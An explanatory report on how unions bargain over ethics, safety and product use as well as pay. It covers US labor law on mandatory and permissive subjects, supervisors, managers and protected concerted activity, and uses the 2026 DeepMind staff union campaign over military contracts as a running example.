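# Unions bargaining over ethics, product use and safety as well as pay

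## How collective bargaining works, and what kinds of demand go beyond pay

On 12 November 2026, two British unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee to clear the way for a ballot of roughly 1,000 staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, according to a WIRED report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The committee is the UK government body that handles disputes over union recognition. The staff behind the campaign want a say in how the company develops and deploys AI, and intend to demand that Google withdraw from its contracts with the US and Israeli militaries.

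Collective bargaining is negotiation between an employer and a union that represents a group of its employees. It normally produces a collective bargaining agreement, a written contract that sets terms for everyone in the group, including those who aren't union members, usually for a few years. Most of these contracts deal mainly with pay, hours, benefits and job security. Some unions have also bargained over issues that mainly affect other people, such as hospital patients, newspaper readers or people attacked with weapons. How much they can achieve depends a good deal on how the bargaining process works.

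### How a union comes to represent a group of workers

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 (NLRA), which the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) applies, sets the rules for collective bargaining in most of the US private sector. Under the Act, a union represents a bargaining unit, a defined group of jobs at an employer. Jobs can be grouped together if the people in them share a "community of interest" in pay, hours and conditions, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *The National Labor Relations Act (NLRA)* (2013). A unit can cover a whole employer, one site or one occupation. The employer and union may agree on its limits, and the NLRB decides if they cannot.

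Unions and employers often cannot agree on which workers belong in a bargaining unit, because each side argues for the unit it expects to win. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2011 case in which nursing assistants at a care centre in Mobile, Alabama, asked for a separate unit, and the employer wanted to include other staff, such as the cooks, the maintenance assistant and the medical records clerk. The National Labor Relations Board sided with the nursing assistants by three votes to one, citing their separate training, supervision, uniforms and shifts. (Later Boards dropped the test it used and then restored it.) The boundary probably matters even more for demands that go beyond pay, because workers in a mixed unit have to agree on what good work is, which members of a single profession already do to some extent.

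Employees usually gain union representation through an election. According to the NLRB's *Conduct Elections*, at least 30% of the employees must support a petition before the Board will act on it, and a majority of the votes cast then decides the election. If 400 employees out of 1,000 vote, 201 of them can choose a representative for all 1,000. The Board certifies a winning union as the "exclusive" agent, so the employer may not negotiate with a rival group or with individual employees instead. Refusing to bargain with the certified union violates the Act and is called an unfair labor practice.

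An employer can also recognise a union without an election, once a majority of the unit has signed cards authorising the union to represent them. The law is less settled on what an employer must do if it sees the cards and doesn't want to recognise the union. Before 2023 it could generally ignore the cards and leave the union to petition for an election. The NLRB's *Cemex* decision that year gave the employer two weeks either to recognise the union or to petition for an election itself. Mondaq's *The Cemex Rules May Be Coming To An End* describes the first ruling against an employer for doing neither. In June 2026 an administrative law judge found that Amazon had broken the law by not responding to a union that claimed cards from about 66% of a group of sorting workers in California.

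*Cemex* went further and made an order to bargain the normal remedy when an employer's misconduct spoils an election. A federal appeals court rejected that part in March 2026, according to National Law Review's *NLRB’s Aggressive Bargaining Order Framework Rejected by Sixth Circuit as Agency Overreach*. In that case, a Kentucky distillery had given each worker a $4 hourly raise and a bottle of bourbon before a vote that the union lost 14 to 45. The court left the two-week rule alone. The NLRB's General Counsel, who decides which cases to prosecute, now wants the Board to reconsider *Cemex*. Since August 2026 the Board has had the three Republican votes it would by custom need to overturn a precedent, but the decision remains binding until it does so, according to Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026).

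### Negotiation and impasse

Under the NLRA, an employer that recognizes a union must meet it and bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", but neither side has to agree to anything, even a first contract. One of the Act's leading supporters told Congress that the bill would bring the workers' representatives to the employer's door but would not inquire into "what happens behind those doors".

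In private talks, the union presents its proposals, the employer responds with its own, and the two sides trade concessions across all the items. Agreement on any one item is usually provisional until there is a full package, which the union then typically puts to its members for a vote. Demands beyond pay are in the same package as pay, so the employer can offer money in return for the union dropping them, and members may well prefer the money.

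A dispute in Wooster, Ohio, shows how such bargaining breaks down. The Supreme Court described it in *NLRB v. Wooster Division of Borg-Warner Corp.* (1958), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Subjects of Bargaining*. The United Automobile Workers won certification at the plant late in 1952 and, with its newly chartered local branch, proposed a contract. The company responded with a package that combined its economic offer with two clauses, which the unions opposed. One required a secret vote of all employees on the company's last offer before any strike, and the other named only the local branch in the contract, not the national union. The unions rejected the package on 15 March 1953, set a deadline of 20 March for a settlement, and struck when none came. A month later they asked whether the company would drop the two clauses if they accepted everything else, and the company refused. The local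 gave in and signed on 5 May.

Five years later, the Supreme Court held that the company could propose those clauses but could not make them a condition of agreement, because of how US law classifies the subjects of bargaining. Without that rule, the dispute would have been an ordinary test of which side could hold out longer.

In labor law, an impasse is a deadlock in good-faith bargaining. The employer may then put its last offer into effect on the subjects where the law requires bargaining. An employer that declares impasse too early commits an unfair labor practice, so the two sides often argue over whether they were really deadlocked. The NLRB considers factors such as the length of the talks, the parties' good faith and the importance of the issue dividing them. The union may strike, or keep working while it looks for another way to apply pressure.

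These rules favor the employer when the union asks for something new. Suppose a union wants a limit on whom the company sells to. If bargaining reaches an impasse, the company can impose its last offer, which will not contain that limit, and remain as free to choose its customers as it was before. The union needs some other source of pressure to change that.

The parties can also bring in a mediator, who helps them talk but has no power to decide the terms. In interest arbitration, a neutral person decides the disputed terms of the new contract. This is more common in public services where employees are not allowed to strike.

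### How a contract is enforced

Grievance arbitration, unlike interest arbitration, begins only after there is a contract and is the usual way to enforce one. Suppose a contract limits each nurse at a hospital to five patients, and a manager assigns a nurse seven. The nurse or the union files a written complaint, called a grievance, which goes first to the supervisor and then up through one or two levels of management. If it isn't settled, the union can take it to an arbitrator whom both sides have agreed to accept. The arbitrator hears evidence, decides whether the hospital broke the contract and may order a remedy, such as back pay or future compliance. Since three Supreme Court decisions in 1960, US courts have generally enforced arbitrators' awards without reconsidering the merits.

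Arbitration is a strong but narrow remedy. The arbitrator's authority comes from the contract, so a numerical limit is much easier for the union to enforce than a promise to "have regard to" patient safety. The union also usually controls which grievances go forward. The patients whom the limit was meant to protect ordinarily have no standing to file a grievance, so they depend on the union to notice the breach and decide that it is worth pursuing.

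Unions usually accept a no-strike clause, a promise not to strike while the contract runs, in exchange for arbitration. Employers value the clause highly because it makes production more predictable, but it can severely constrain a union with ethical demands. An employer that takes on an objectionable customer in the second year of a four-year contract has probably not breached the contract, so the union has nothing to take to arbitration, and a broadly worded no-strike clause may also rule out a strike. Workers who strike in breach of the clause risk dismissal. The union's leverage is greatest around the date the contract expires, and a union that misses that date may have to wait years for the next.

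### Different laws for different workers

The NLRA doesn't cover railway and airline employees, who come under the Railway Labor Act of 1926. A federal board mediates their disputes over new contracts and decides when to release the parties from mediation, and workers can lawfully strike only after a further cooling-off period. The NLRA also excludes federal, state and local government employees. States write their own laws for teachers, public nurses and other state and local staff. Some require public employers to bargain, many forbid strikes, and North Carolina bars its public employers from signing union contracts. Federal employees have a separate statute and may not strike.

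In Britain, a union writes to the employer asking for recognition, and the employer has ten working days to reply. If it declines but offers to negotiate, as Google did in May, the two sides have 20 working days for talks and can agree to extend them (Reuters, 2026). If the talks fail, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, which may order a ballot. Staff at the British studios of Rockstar Games, the maker of Grand Theft Auto, voted against recognition by 75.3% to 24.7% in November 2026, on a turnout of 93.2%. A yes vote would have obliged the company to bargain over pay, overtime, bonuses, leave and pensions, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026).

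British agreements also differ in legal force, because the law presumes that a collective agreement is not a binding contract between union and employer unless it includes a provision making it one. Instead, its terms usually bind the employer through each worker's employment contract. This works well enough for a pay scale, but a promise about the company's customers is hard to read as a term of any one person's job.

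### Four kinds of demand beyond pay

Demands beyond pay fall into four kinds, which differ mainly in what the employer would have to give up.

The demands beyond pay that are closest to ordinary bargaining concern working conditions that also protect the public, such as a limit on the number of patients per nurse. The limit makes the shift bearable for the nurse and is meant to make the ward safer, and the union can argue for it entirely as a matter of its members' workload.

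Professional standards and the right to refuse concern how people do their jobs and what they can be told to do. A conscience clause, for instance, lets an individual decline particular work on moral or professional grounds without punishment. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reported that the DeepMind staff have asked for a right of this sort. An employer can often accept such a clause because it can give the task to somebody else. This also limits the clause's effect, since the work still gets done unless so many people refuse that no one suitable is left.

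Some demands concern products and customers. The union wants to influence what the organisation makes or whom it supplies, as when the same DeepMind staff call for an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military. An employer can't meet such a demand by reassigning staff. Employers tend to see these decisions as central to running a business, so they resist union influence over them.

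A union can also ask the employer to do something for people outside the workforce, with little change to its members' own tasks. For example, a teachers' union might ask a school district to help find housing for homeless pupils.

Proposals do not always fit a single category. The DeepMind staff also want an independent ethics body. Depending on how the demand is drafted, this could be an advisory body, which would resemble a professional standard, or one that could veto contracts, which would be a way of choosing customers. A union may have more success with one version than the other.

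### Five questions to ask of any demand

A union can announce a demand, and even win a clause, without changing much. Five questions help to tell how far it got.

1. Could the union make the employer discuss it? US law divides the subjects of bargaining into mandatory, permissive and illegal ones, and an employer may decline to talk about anything that is not mandatory. The same quarrel is under way in London. DeepMind described the request it turned down in May as one to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", in a statement carried by Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). By December it was arguing that staff could not negotiate over which contracts and technologies they work on, according to employees who spoke to Steinhorn (2026) for *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*.

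2. Did the two sides write it down? In February 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, removed from its ethics guidelines a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons development. A company can withdraw a policy of its own whenever it likes. Withdrawing a term of a union contract before the contract ends normally takes the union's consent.

3. Could anyone enforce it? That takes wording definite enough for an arbitrator or a court to apply, and somebody with both the right to complain and a reason to.

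4. Who bore the cost? It may fall on shareholders or taxpayers, on members who gave up part of a raise, on strikers who lost their wages, or on the public, if a strike closes a hospital or a school.

5. Did the outcome for the public change? This is the hardest to answer, since a clause is only evidence of a promise. A hospital might meet a staffing limit by closing beds. A company that gives up a customer may see a competitor take the order, and Google's spokeswoman has described the firm as one member of "a broad consortium of leading AI labs" and technology companies that serve national security. If Google left, the others could presumably carry on.

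## Which demands a US employer must bargain over

The National Labor Relations Act requires employers to bargain over pay, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment". In 1947 the House proposed a closed list of subjects, which included pay rates, layoff procedures, vacations and workplace safety. Congress chose the general wording instead, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981), leaving the NLRB and the courts to decide which subjects count. How they classify a union's demand, such as one to protect patients or readers or to stop a sale, determines what pressure the union may lawfully use.

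### Mandatory, permissive and illegal subjects

The Supreme Court drew the main distinction in *Borg-Warner*, the 1958 case about the plant in Wooster. It found that both of the company's clauses were lawful but neither set a term of employment. The strike-vote clause dealt with relations between the workers and their union, and the other clause would have kept the certified national union out of the contract. By refusing to sign a contract without these clauses, the company had in effect refused to bargain about pay and hours.

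Labor lawyers now sort every possible demand into one of three classes:

| | Mandatory subject | Permissive subject | Illegal subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the other side discuss it? | Yes, in good faith | No | No |
| May either side hold out for it? | Yes, to impasse, and the union may strike | No | No |
| May the employer act alone? | Generally only after impasse, or if the union has waived bargaining | Yes, unless a contract forbids it | Not by means of an unlawful clause |
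| Does a signed clause bind? | Yes | Yes, while the contract runs | No |

The ban on holding out applies to unions as well. A union that strikes for a permissive demand breaks its duty to bargain, and the strikers may lose their legal protection. An employer must give the union the information it needs to understand the problem if the subject is mandatory, but usually not if it is permissive.

Permissive terms also have less legal protection once they are in a contract. In *Allied Chemical Workers v. Pittsburgh Plate Glass* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer that changes a permissive term during the contract does not commit an unfair labor practice, so the union has to go to arbitration or sue for breach of contract. After the contract expires, the employer must generally keep the mandatory terms in place while the parties negotiate a new one, but it can drop the permissive terms.

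### Decisions at the core of the business

In 1964 the Supreme Court held that Fibreboard Paper Products, a California manufacturer, should have bargained with its union before replacing its unionised maintenance workers with a contractor's employees in 1959. The company had put different people on the same work in the same plant to save on staffing, benefits and overtime, costs that unions and employers had long bargained over successfully. It had invested no new capital and had not changed its basic operation.

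Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result, but argued in a concurring opinion that the duty to bargain does not extend to decisions "at the core of entrepreneurial control", such as what to produce, how to invest capital and whether to stay in business. Two other justices joined his opinion. It has had more influence than most majority opinions on the subject, although a concurrence doesn't bind lower courts.

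The Court used Stewart's phrase again in *Ford Motor Co. v. NLRB* (1979), this time in the union's favour. An outside caterer ran the cafeterias and vending machines at a Ford parts plant near Chicago, and Ford refused to bargain when prices went up. The Court ruled that Ford had to bargain. Workers have to eat during a shift, so the price of food is part of their working environment, and Ford was not in the business of selling food. It didn't matter that another firm ran the service, since Ford kept some control over the prices. A fairly minor subject that involves a third party can therefore still be mandatory, provided it affects the employees' own working day.

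*First National Maintenance* is the most important of these cases for unions that want a say over customers, because it involved an employer's decision to drop one. The company supplied cleaners to a Brooklyn nursing home, which had cut the weekly fee it paid from $500 to $250. The roughly 35 cleaners there voted for a union in March 1977. In July the company demanded the old fee, didn't get it and ended the contract. It gave the cleaners three days' notice and refused the union's request for a delay to bargain.

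The U.S. Supreme Court divided management decisions into three kinds. Employers need not bargain over decisions that affect employment only indirectly, such as advertising, product design and financing. They must bargain over decisions that are almost wholly about employment, such as the order of layoffs, production quotas and work rules. The company's decision to end the nursing home contract fell in between, because it eliminated jobs but depended on whether the customer was profitable. For decisions of that kind, the Court required bargaining only if the benefit to labor relations and the bargaining process outweighs the burden on the business. It held that the company had no duty to bargain over its decision, because management might need speed or secrecy and a union could use a right to bargain simply to cause delay.

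Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that this test considered only management's interests, not the workers'. The test also leaves out people outside the company, so even if a union showed that a contract endangers thousands of people, that would not be a reason to make the employer bargain over it. The Court had put "product type and design" among the decisions with only an indirect effect on employment, so a demand about what a company makes would probably fail before anyone applied the test.

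The union kept the right to bargain over how the decision affected employees, which is called effects bargaining. The Court required this to happen "in a meaningful manner and at a meaningful time", and the company eventually agreed to severance pay. If an employer skips effects bargaining, the Board usually orders limited back pay, normally at least two weeks' worth. If a firm takes on a weapons order, the same right would probably let its union bargain over transfers, retraining and hours, but not over the order itself.

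### The Pottstown Mercury's code of ethics

The leading case on ethics rules began at the Pottstown Mercury, a suburban Philadelphia newspaper with a circulation of about 30,000. The federal appeals court in Washington set out the facts in *Newspaper Guild of Greater Philadelphia, Local 10 v. National Labor Relations Board* (1980). The Guild represented about 58 people at the paper, from reporters to maintenance staff. On 15 April 1974 the publisher posted a code of ethics, printed it in the paper and sent every employee a copy with their pay. He cited Watergate and a general decline in integrity, and he considered it management's prerogative to set ethical standards.

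The code forbade employees to accept anything of value. It also told them to avoid second jobs, political involvement, public office and community service if these compromised their integrity. It applied to everyone "under penalty of discipline", and anyone who did not fully subscribe to it was to come forward and explain why. Before the code, staff had freely used complimentary tickets to baseball games, circuses and the Miss America contest, and the editor had often handed them out himself.

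In May the publisher sent warning letters to a reporter and a copyreader who had an interest in a local advertising agency. He had known about the agency for some time but objected only after it gave a property developer the advertising rates of other newspapers in the area but not the Mercury's. The Guild asked to bargain over the code in June, the company refused, and the Guild filed charges with the NLRB.

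An administrative law judge ruled that the company had to bargain over the whole code. In 1977 the Board held that management could decide the code's content but that the penalties were a mandatory subject of bargaining. The court of appeals rejected this division, holding that a rule and its penalty are either both mandatory subjects or both not. It quoted a Board member who, dissenting in an earlier case, had asked how anyone could bargain over a penalty for "multiple violations" without discussing what was being violated.

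On the content, the D.C. Circuit adopted Stewart's concurrence and reasoned that credibility is to a newspaper roughly what machinery is to a manufacturer. A publisher could therefore make reasonable rules against conflicts of interest without bargaining. But the Board had to examine each rule separately. A gift meant to influence coverage differs from a baseball ticket that a team sends to every journalist in town, and public relations work for an advertiser differs from serving on a community board. Some rules might also suit reporters but not maintenance workers.

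In explaining Stewart's view, the court listed decisions that the law had never required employers to bargain over, including "failures to bid on certain contracts" and changes in a company's product line. The court did not need this list to decide a case about newspaper ethics, so later courts need not follow it. But these decisions are close to what a union asks for when it wants its employer to turn down military work.

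The case went back to the Board, which took until 1987 to decide it again. The NLRB's *Peerless Publications, Inc. (Pottstown Mercury)* (1987) starts from a presumption that rules backed by discipline are mandatory subjects. To escape bargaining, an employer has to show three things:

1. The rule protects the core purpose of the enterprise.
2. It is narrowly tailored to the employer's legitimate and necessary objectives, and is neither vague nor overly broad.
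3. It covers only the employees to whom it needs to apply.

The Board did not decide whether any of the code met the first requirement, because all of it failed the other two. The code applied to all employees alike. Its demand that dissenters come forward made them bypass their union and deal directly with the publisher. Parts of the code also conflicted. It declared that there was "no excuse for inaccuracies" and required prompt correction of errors, so an employee who made a mistake could lose his job whether or not he corrected it. The Board ordered the Mercury to rescind the code and its general office rules in full, but left it free to write a narrower code.

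The case concerned a rule that an employer imposed on its staff, so it did not settle whether an employer must bargain when a union proposes ethical terms of its own. The Guild had made such a proposal in the 1973 contract talks, the year before the code appeared. It proposed that no employee should have to perform, over his protest, "any practice which in his judgment compromises his integrity". The Mercury opposed the idea at first, then agreed to narrower terms in the final contract. It promised to consult the employee concerned before it retracted a story for inaccuracy, and to provide legal protection to an employee who withheld a source on the advice of the paper's lawyer.

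The Board's reasoning would probably help a union proposal to protect employees from discipline for refusing an assignment more than a proposal to tell the publisher what to print. The Mercury's code was presumptively mandatory because employees could lose their jobs under it, and protection for refusing an assignment has the same connection to job security. Telling the publisher what to print lacks that connection and interferes with the editorial control that the court most wanted to protect.

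### Flu masks and management-rights clauses

A broad reading of the Mercury case would have let employers avoid a great deal of bargaining, since most can describe their important rules as essential to their mission. How broadly to read it became an issue at Virginia Mason Hospital in Seattle, where the Washington State Nurses Association represented about 600 nurses. In 2004 the hospital announced that all staff must get flu shots, and the union took this to arbitration and won. In January 2006 the hospital instead required unvaccinated nurses to wear a face mask or take antiviral medication. An administrative law judge held that the hospital had no duty to bargain because protecting patients was its core purpose.

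The Board reversed him by two votes to one. The NLRB's *Virginia Mason Hospital* (2011) limits the core-purpose exception essentially to newspapers, whose editorial independence the First Amendment protects. The majority pointed out that a manufacturer also needs punctual, sober workers to achieve its purpose, yet attendance and drug policies are mandatory subjects. The Board had already refused to apply the exception to a supermarket that made pharmacists use scanners to check prescriptions. Member Brian Hayes dissented, saying he could see little more central to the hospital's purpose than not giving influenza to its patients, who were 76 years old on average.

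Under the 2011 decision, an employer outside the news business can't refuse to discuss a work rule merely because the rule serves its mission. This helps any union that can present a safety demand as a working condition. The union's right to bargain covers demands for looser safety rules as well as stricter ones, and the nurses used it to contest a measure meant to protect patients.

The nurses then lost the case on a different ground. Their contract contained a management-rights clause, which lists what the employer may decide alone. Such a clause can waive the union's right to bargain over a mandatory subject while the contract runs. The nurses' clause let the hospital "determine the materials and equipment to be used" and introduce improved methods and procedures. In June 2012 the Board ruled that this language covered the masks, as Littler's *NLRB Finds Union Waiver in Two Recent Decisions*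 reported. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, was surprised that such general language was enough to waive the right. The NLRB (2012) did find that the hospital had broken the law by giving the union false information and supplying other information late.

In the same week the Board decided a case about Kennametal, a toolmaker that had introduced a safety checklist without bargaining. The union had agreed in its contract to cooperate in enforcing reasonable safety rules "as may from time to time be established", and the Board read this as a waiver of the right to bargain over the checklist. A union that cares about safety might agree to such a clause without noticing that it gives up this right. Kennametal still had to answer the union's request for information about the checklist, because the union also wanted the information to bargain over the checklist's effects.

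Neither ruling is a secure precedent, because in 2014 the Supreme Court found the appointments of two of the three Board members in each case invalid. The NLRB's *Information on Decisions Issued by January 4, 2012 Board Member Appointees* marks the Virginia Mason case as closed, and the NLRB's *Virginia Mason Medical Center* docket lists no new decision. The 2011 ruling does not have this defect.

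The NLRB has also changed its position on how explicit a waiver must be. For decades it required a "clear and unmistakable" waiver. In *MV Transportation*, in 2019, it switched to "contract coverage", which lets an employer make a change alone if it falls within the general scope of the contract's language. The Board returned to the older test in December 2024, but the D.C. Circuit still uses contract coverage, and any employer that loses before the Board may appeal there. A broad management-rights clause is therefore risky for a union under either test. One hospital contract in an NLRB case reserved to management the "policies, modes, and methods of providing patient care", which on its face covers much of what nurses might want to negotiate.

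### When the demand concerns another company

Some demands are unlawful even if the employer agrees to them. Section 8(e) of the Act, added in 1959, bans hot-cargo agreements, in which an employer promises not to handle another firm's goods or do business with it. The name comes from truck drivers' contracts that let members refuse freight from companies in dispute with a union. Congress wanted to keep businesses out of other firms' labor disputes. It made exceptions for the garment industry and for work at construction sites, but elsewhere such a clause is void.

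Read literally, the ban would cover many ordinary clauses, because almost any limit on contracting out stops an employer from doing business with somebody. The Supreme Court dealt with this in *National Woodwork Manufacturers Association v. NLRB* (1967). Philadelphia carpenters had a contract saying they would not handle doors that a factory had cut and fitted. When a builder on a housing project bought such doors, the union told its members not to hang them, and the door makers complained that this was an illegal boycott.

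The Court upheld the clause five to four. Carpenters had traditionally cut and fitted doors on site, and the union was trying to keep that work for them. It was not objecting to the factory's labor policies. Such a clause is lawful if the union's aim is what lawyers call work preservation, which means keeping work for the employees it represents, rather than achieving some aim elsewhere.

This distinction causes problems for ethical demands, whose aim usually is elsewhere. If a union asks an employer to promise never to deal with a named company or army because of how it behaves, the clause is unrelated to preserving work, and its wording comes close to what Section 8(e) prohibits. It's less certain how a court would treat a clause based on moral objections rather than a labor dispute. A union runs less risk if it drafts the clause around what its own members can be required to do.

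### How permissive demands get into contracts

Many permissive terms get into contracts, because the law only prevents a union from insisting on them. An employer may accept one in return for a smaller raise, or because refusing would embarrass it in public. A union can lawfully hold firm on pay, which is mandatory, and tell the employer what else would make a settlement easier, as long as it doesn't make the permissive term a condition of signing. The Mercury's promise to consult its reporters before retracting a story got into a contract through this kind of trading, and nobody had to decide whether it was mandatory or permissive.

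Unions also reword demands so that they concern employment. Nurses, for example, ask for a limit on patients per nurse rather than for better care in general. Unions can also usefully ask for notice and information. In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court observed that labor contracts rarely gave unions a part in decisions about the scope of a business, but more often provided for advance notice and bargaining over the effects of such decisions. A union that learns early of a planned business contract at least has time to object in public.

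### What the NLRB can do about a refusal to bargain

For most of 2025 the Board could not decide cases, because it needs three members to act and President Trump's dismissal of Gwynne Wilcox in January left it with two. Regional offices still held elections and judges still heard complaints, but if an employer lost before a judge and appealed, the Board could not rule. The Senate confirmed two new members in December 2025, which restored the quorum. The Board's Republican majority could now reconsider the waiver test as well as *Cemex*.

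The Board also faces challenges to its structure. In August 2025 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi upheld orders stopping the Board from pursuing cases against SpaceX and two other companies. The court thought the rules protecting Board members and the agency's judges from dismissal were probably unconstitutional.

When the Board finds that an employer has refused to bargain, its remedies are modest. The 1987 order against the Mercury was fairly typical. The paper had to withdraw the rules and the two warning letters, compensate anyone who had lost money because it enforced them, bargain if the Guild asked, sign any resulting agreement and post a notice for 60 days. The Board can't fine an employer for refusing to bargain. The Supreme Court held in *H.K. Porter Co. v. NLRB* (1970) that the Board also can't write a term into the contract, even if the employer rejected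 that term in bad faith. If the employer ignores the order, the Board has to ask a court of appeals to enforce it.

All this can take so long that an employer may gain by refusing even if it expects to lose. The Guild waited almost 13 years for its order. George Washington University Hospital began bargaining with a union in November 2016 and later withdrew recognition. The Board issued a decision in 2021 but had to vacate it because one member should have recused himself, according to National Law Review's *NLRB Finds GW Hospital Failed to Bargain in Good Faith*. The Board ruled for the union in May 2024, seven and a half years after the talks began.

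## Who may bargain in the US, and which protests the law protects

An employer owes a duty to bargain only to people the NLRA counts as employees. The Act excludes supervisors, and the courts have also excluded managers. These exclusions matter for ethical demands because the people who know most about a product's dangers are often senior enough to be excluded. Section 7 also protects some protests by employees without a union, but far from all.

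### Supervisors

The *National Labor Relations Act* lists twelve powers that can make someone a supervisor: to hire, transfer, suspend, lay off, recall, promote, discharge, assign, reward or discipline other employees, to direct them responsibly, or to settle their grievances. One is enough if the person holds it in the employer's interest and needs independent judgment to use it. Recommending such actions also counts if the employer normally follows the recommendations. Job titles don't determine who is a supervisor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Definition of "Supervisor" Under the National Labor Relations Act* (2012). A "team leader" who hands out a fixed rota is probably an employee, while an engineer with no management title who decides which colleague gets which task may be a supervisor.

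Hospitals have fought many of these cases, because experienced nurses direct aides and junior nurses. The Board used to say that nurses who used ordinary professional judgment to direct less skilled staff were not using "independent judgment" under the Act. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *NLRB v. Kentucky River Community Care* (2001). In *Oakwood Healthcare* (2006), the Board ruled that the permanent charge nurses in most units of a Michigan hospital were supervisors, because they weighed patients' needs and nurses' skills when assigning nurses to patients. Nurses who only took turns in the role remained employees.

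Supervisors may join a union, but their employer doesn't have to bargain with it on their behalf. The employer can also usually dismiss them for joining a protest that would be protected if ordinary employees took part.

### Managers, and the professors who ran their university

The Act does not mention managerial employees, but the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace Co.* (1974) that Congress had meant to exclude them. The case concerned 25 buyers in an aerospace company's purchasing department. The Board had wanted to exclude only managers involved in labor relations, since it thought only they would face a conflict between union and employer. By five votes to four, the Court excluded everyone who formulates management policy and puts it into effect. The Board then reexamined the buyers' jobs and decided that they were not managers.

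The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Yeshiva University* (1980) applied the exclusion to an entire group of professionals, the full-time faculty at ten of the university's schools in New York. They had voted for a union, but the university refused to bargain with it. The professors decided which courses to offer, how to grade and, in effect, which students to admit. The administration accepted most of their recommendations on hiring and tenure. When one school's director proposed moving to Brooklyn to attract students, the faculty voted it down and the school stayed in Manhattan.

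The Court ruled against the union by five to four. It reasoned that, in industrial terms, the faculty determined the product, the terms on which the university offered it and the customers. The Board had argued that professors were not aligned with management because the university expected them to use independent professional judgment. The majority replied that a university depends on that judgment to make its policies, so the faculty's professional interests could not be separated from the institution's. The majority also held that the administration's power to veto faculty decisions did not matter, because the administration rarely used it.

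The professors lost the right to bargain because they already had the kind of control that an ethically minded union would ask for. If a union won its members a real vote on products or customers, the employer might later argue that they had become managers and so had lost the right to bargain too.

The Court set limits, saying that professionals who make routine decisions on projects assigned to them are still employees, even if union membership divides their loyalties. Architects and engineers who lead project teams are covered despite having substantial authority to plan the work and evaluate the team. Professors are not managers merely because they choose the content of their own courses and supervise their own research. A senior engineer has a weaker claim to coverage if she also sits on a committee whose recommendations the company normally adopts, because the Court looked at effective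 control rather than final authority.

*How Managerial are Faculty?*, from the American Association of University Professors, argued that *Yeshiva* had seriously hampered bargaining at private colleges and that administrators had since become more top-down. In *Pacific Lutheran University* (2014), the Board began to require firmer proof that faculty actually control university policy. *Key NLRB Decision Opens a Wide Door for Faculty Organizing* (2015), by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, called the decision stunning. The case was about contingent teachers who were not eligible for tenure, so it most helped people lower in the hierarchy.

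### The separate vote for professionals

The Board can't put professionals who are neither supervisors nor managers in a unit with non-professionals unless a majority of those professionals vote for it. Other employees don't have this choice. To count as professional, work must be mainly intellectual, require constant discretion, produce output that can't be measured by the hour and need advanced knowledge of a kind usually gained through long specialised study.

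Suppose a union wants to represent 100 engineers and 300 technicians together. The engineers' ballot asks whether they want to share a unit with the technicians and whether they want the union. If most engineers agree to share, the Board counts all 400 employees' votes on the union together. If they don't, it counts the engineers' votes separately, and the engineers may end up with their own unit, or with no union while the technicians have one.

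A unit of only professionals may agree more readily on ethical demands, but it's smaller, and a strike by 100 engineers may disrupt production less than a strike by the whole workforce.

### What employees may do without a union

Section 7 protects employees who engage in "concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection". They must act together, or at least on one another's behalf, for a purpose that concerns their interests as employees.

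The leading example is from 5 January 1959, when the temperature in Baltimore fell to 11 degrees Fahrenheit and a machine shop's furnace broke down. The foreman remarked that if the men had any guts they would go home, and seven of the eight machinists did. The company fired them that morning. The workers had no union and had made no demand before they left.

In *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co.* (1962), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Board's order to reinstate, with back pay, workers fired for walking out of a cold shop. Section 7 protected them even though they had made no specific demand and had broken a company rule against leaving without permission. The company was already repairing the furnace, but the Court held that the workers were protected whether or not walking out was wise. The Court also said that Section 7 doesn't protect protests that are unlawful,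 violent, in breach of contract or "indefensible" because they are disloyal to the employer.

A worker who acts alone has weaker legal protection. In spring 2020 a nurse refused to work with shared isolation gowns and wrote to the hospital about them. The NLRB did not consider the refusal concerted activity, because the nurse had talked to a colleague about the gowns but had not tried to organise anything. The letter also dealt only with the nurse's own disgust and fear for their family.

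A union contract can help an employee who protests alone. In *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems* (1984), a driver refused to take out a truck that he believed had faulty brakes, and his contract said that drivers did not have to use unsafe vehicles. The Supreme Court held that an employee who reasonably and honestly invokes a right in a collective agreement is engaged in concerted activity, even if nobody joins him. The same reasoning would help someone who relied on a conscience clause.

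Section 7 also gives strikers only limited security. An employer can't fire employees for a lawful strike over pay or conditions, but it may hire permanent replacements and make the strikers wait for vacancies. The law generally doesn't protect employees who stay at work, draw their pay and refuse only the tasks they object to, because the Board treats this as a partial strike. This is a serious problem for employees who object to only one project.

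### Causes beyond the workplace

Employees may also seek help from people other than their employer. In 1974 a union at Eastex, a paper manufacturer in Silsbee, Texas, wanted to hand out a newsletter in non-working areas of the plant. One article asked employees to write to legislators to oppose adding the state's "right-to-work" law, which bans compulsory union membership, to the Texas constitution. Another criticised President Nixon's veto of a higher minimum wage and urged readers to register to vote. The company objected that it had no control over either issue.

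In *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the employees' right to distribute both articles. Section 7 covers employees' efforts to improve their situation at work through legislatures, courts and agencies, as well as support for other companies' employees. The staff at Eastex already earned more than the minimum wage, but the Board could reasonably conclude that a higher minimum tends to push up negotiated wages.

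The Court accepted that at some point the connection with employees' interests becomes too remote, and left the Board to decide where. It also suggested in a footnote that employees might have more freedom to speak about an issue outside their employer's control than to strike over it. A petition for a law to protect employees who report dangers is therefore fairly likely to be protected. A petition about a foreign war is much less likely to be, unless it also deals with what the signatories must do at work.

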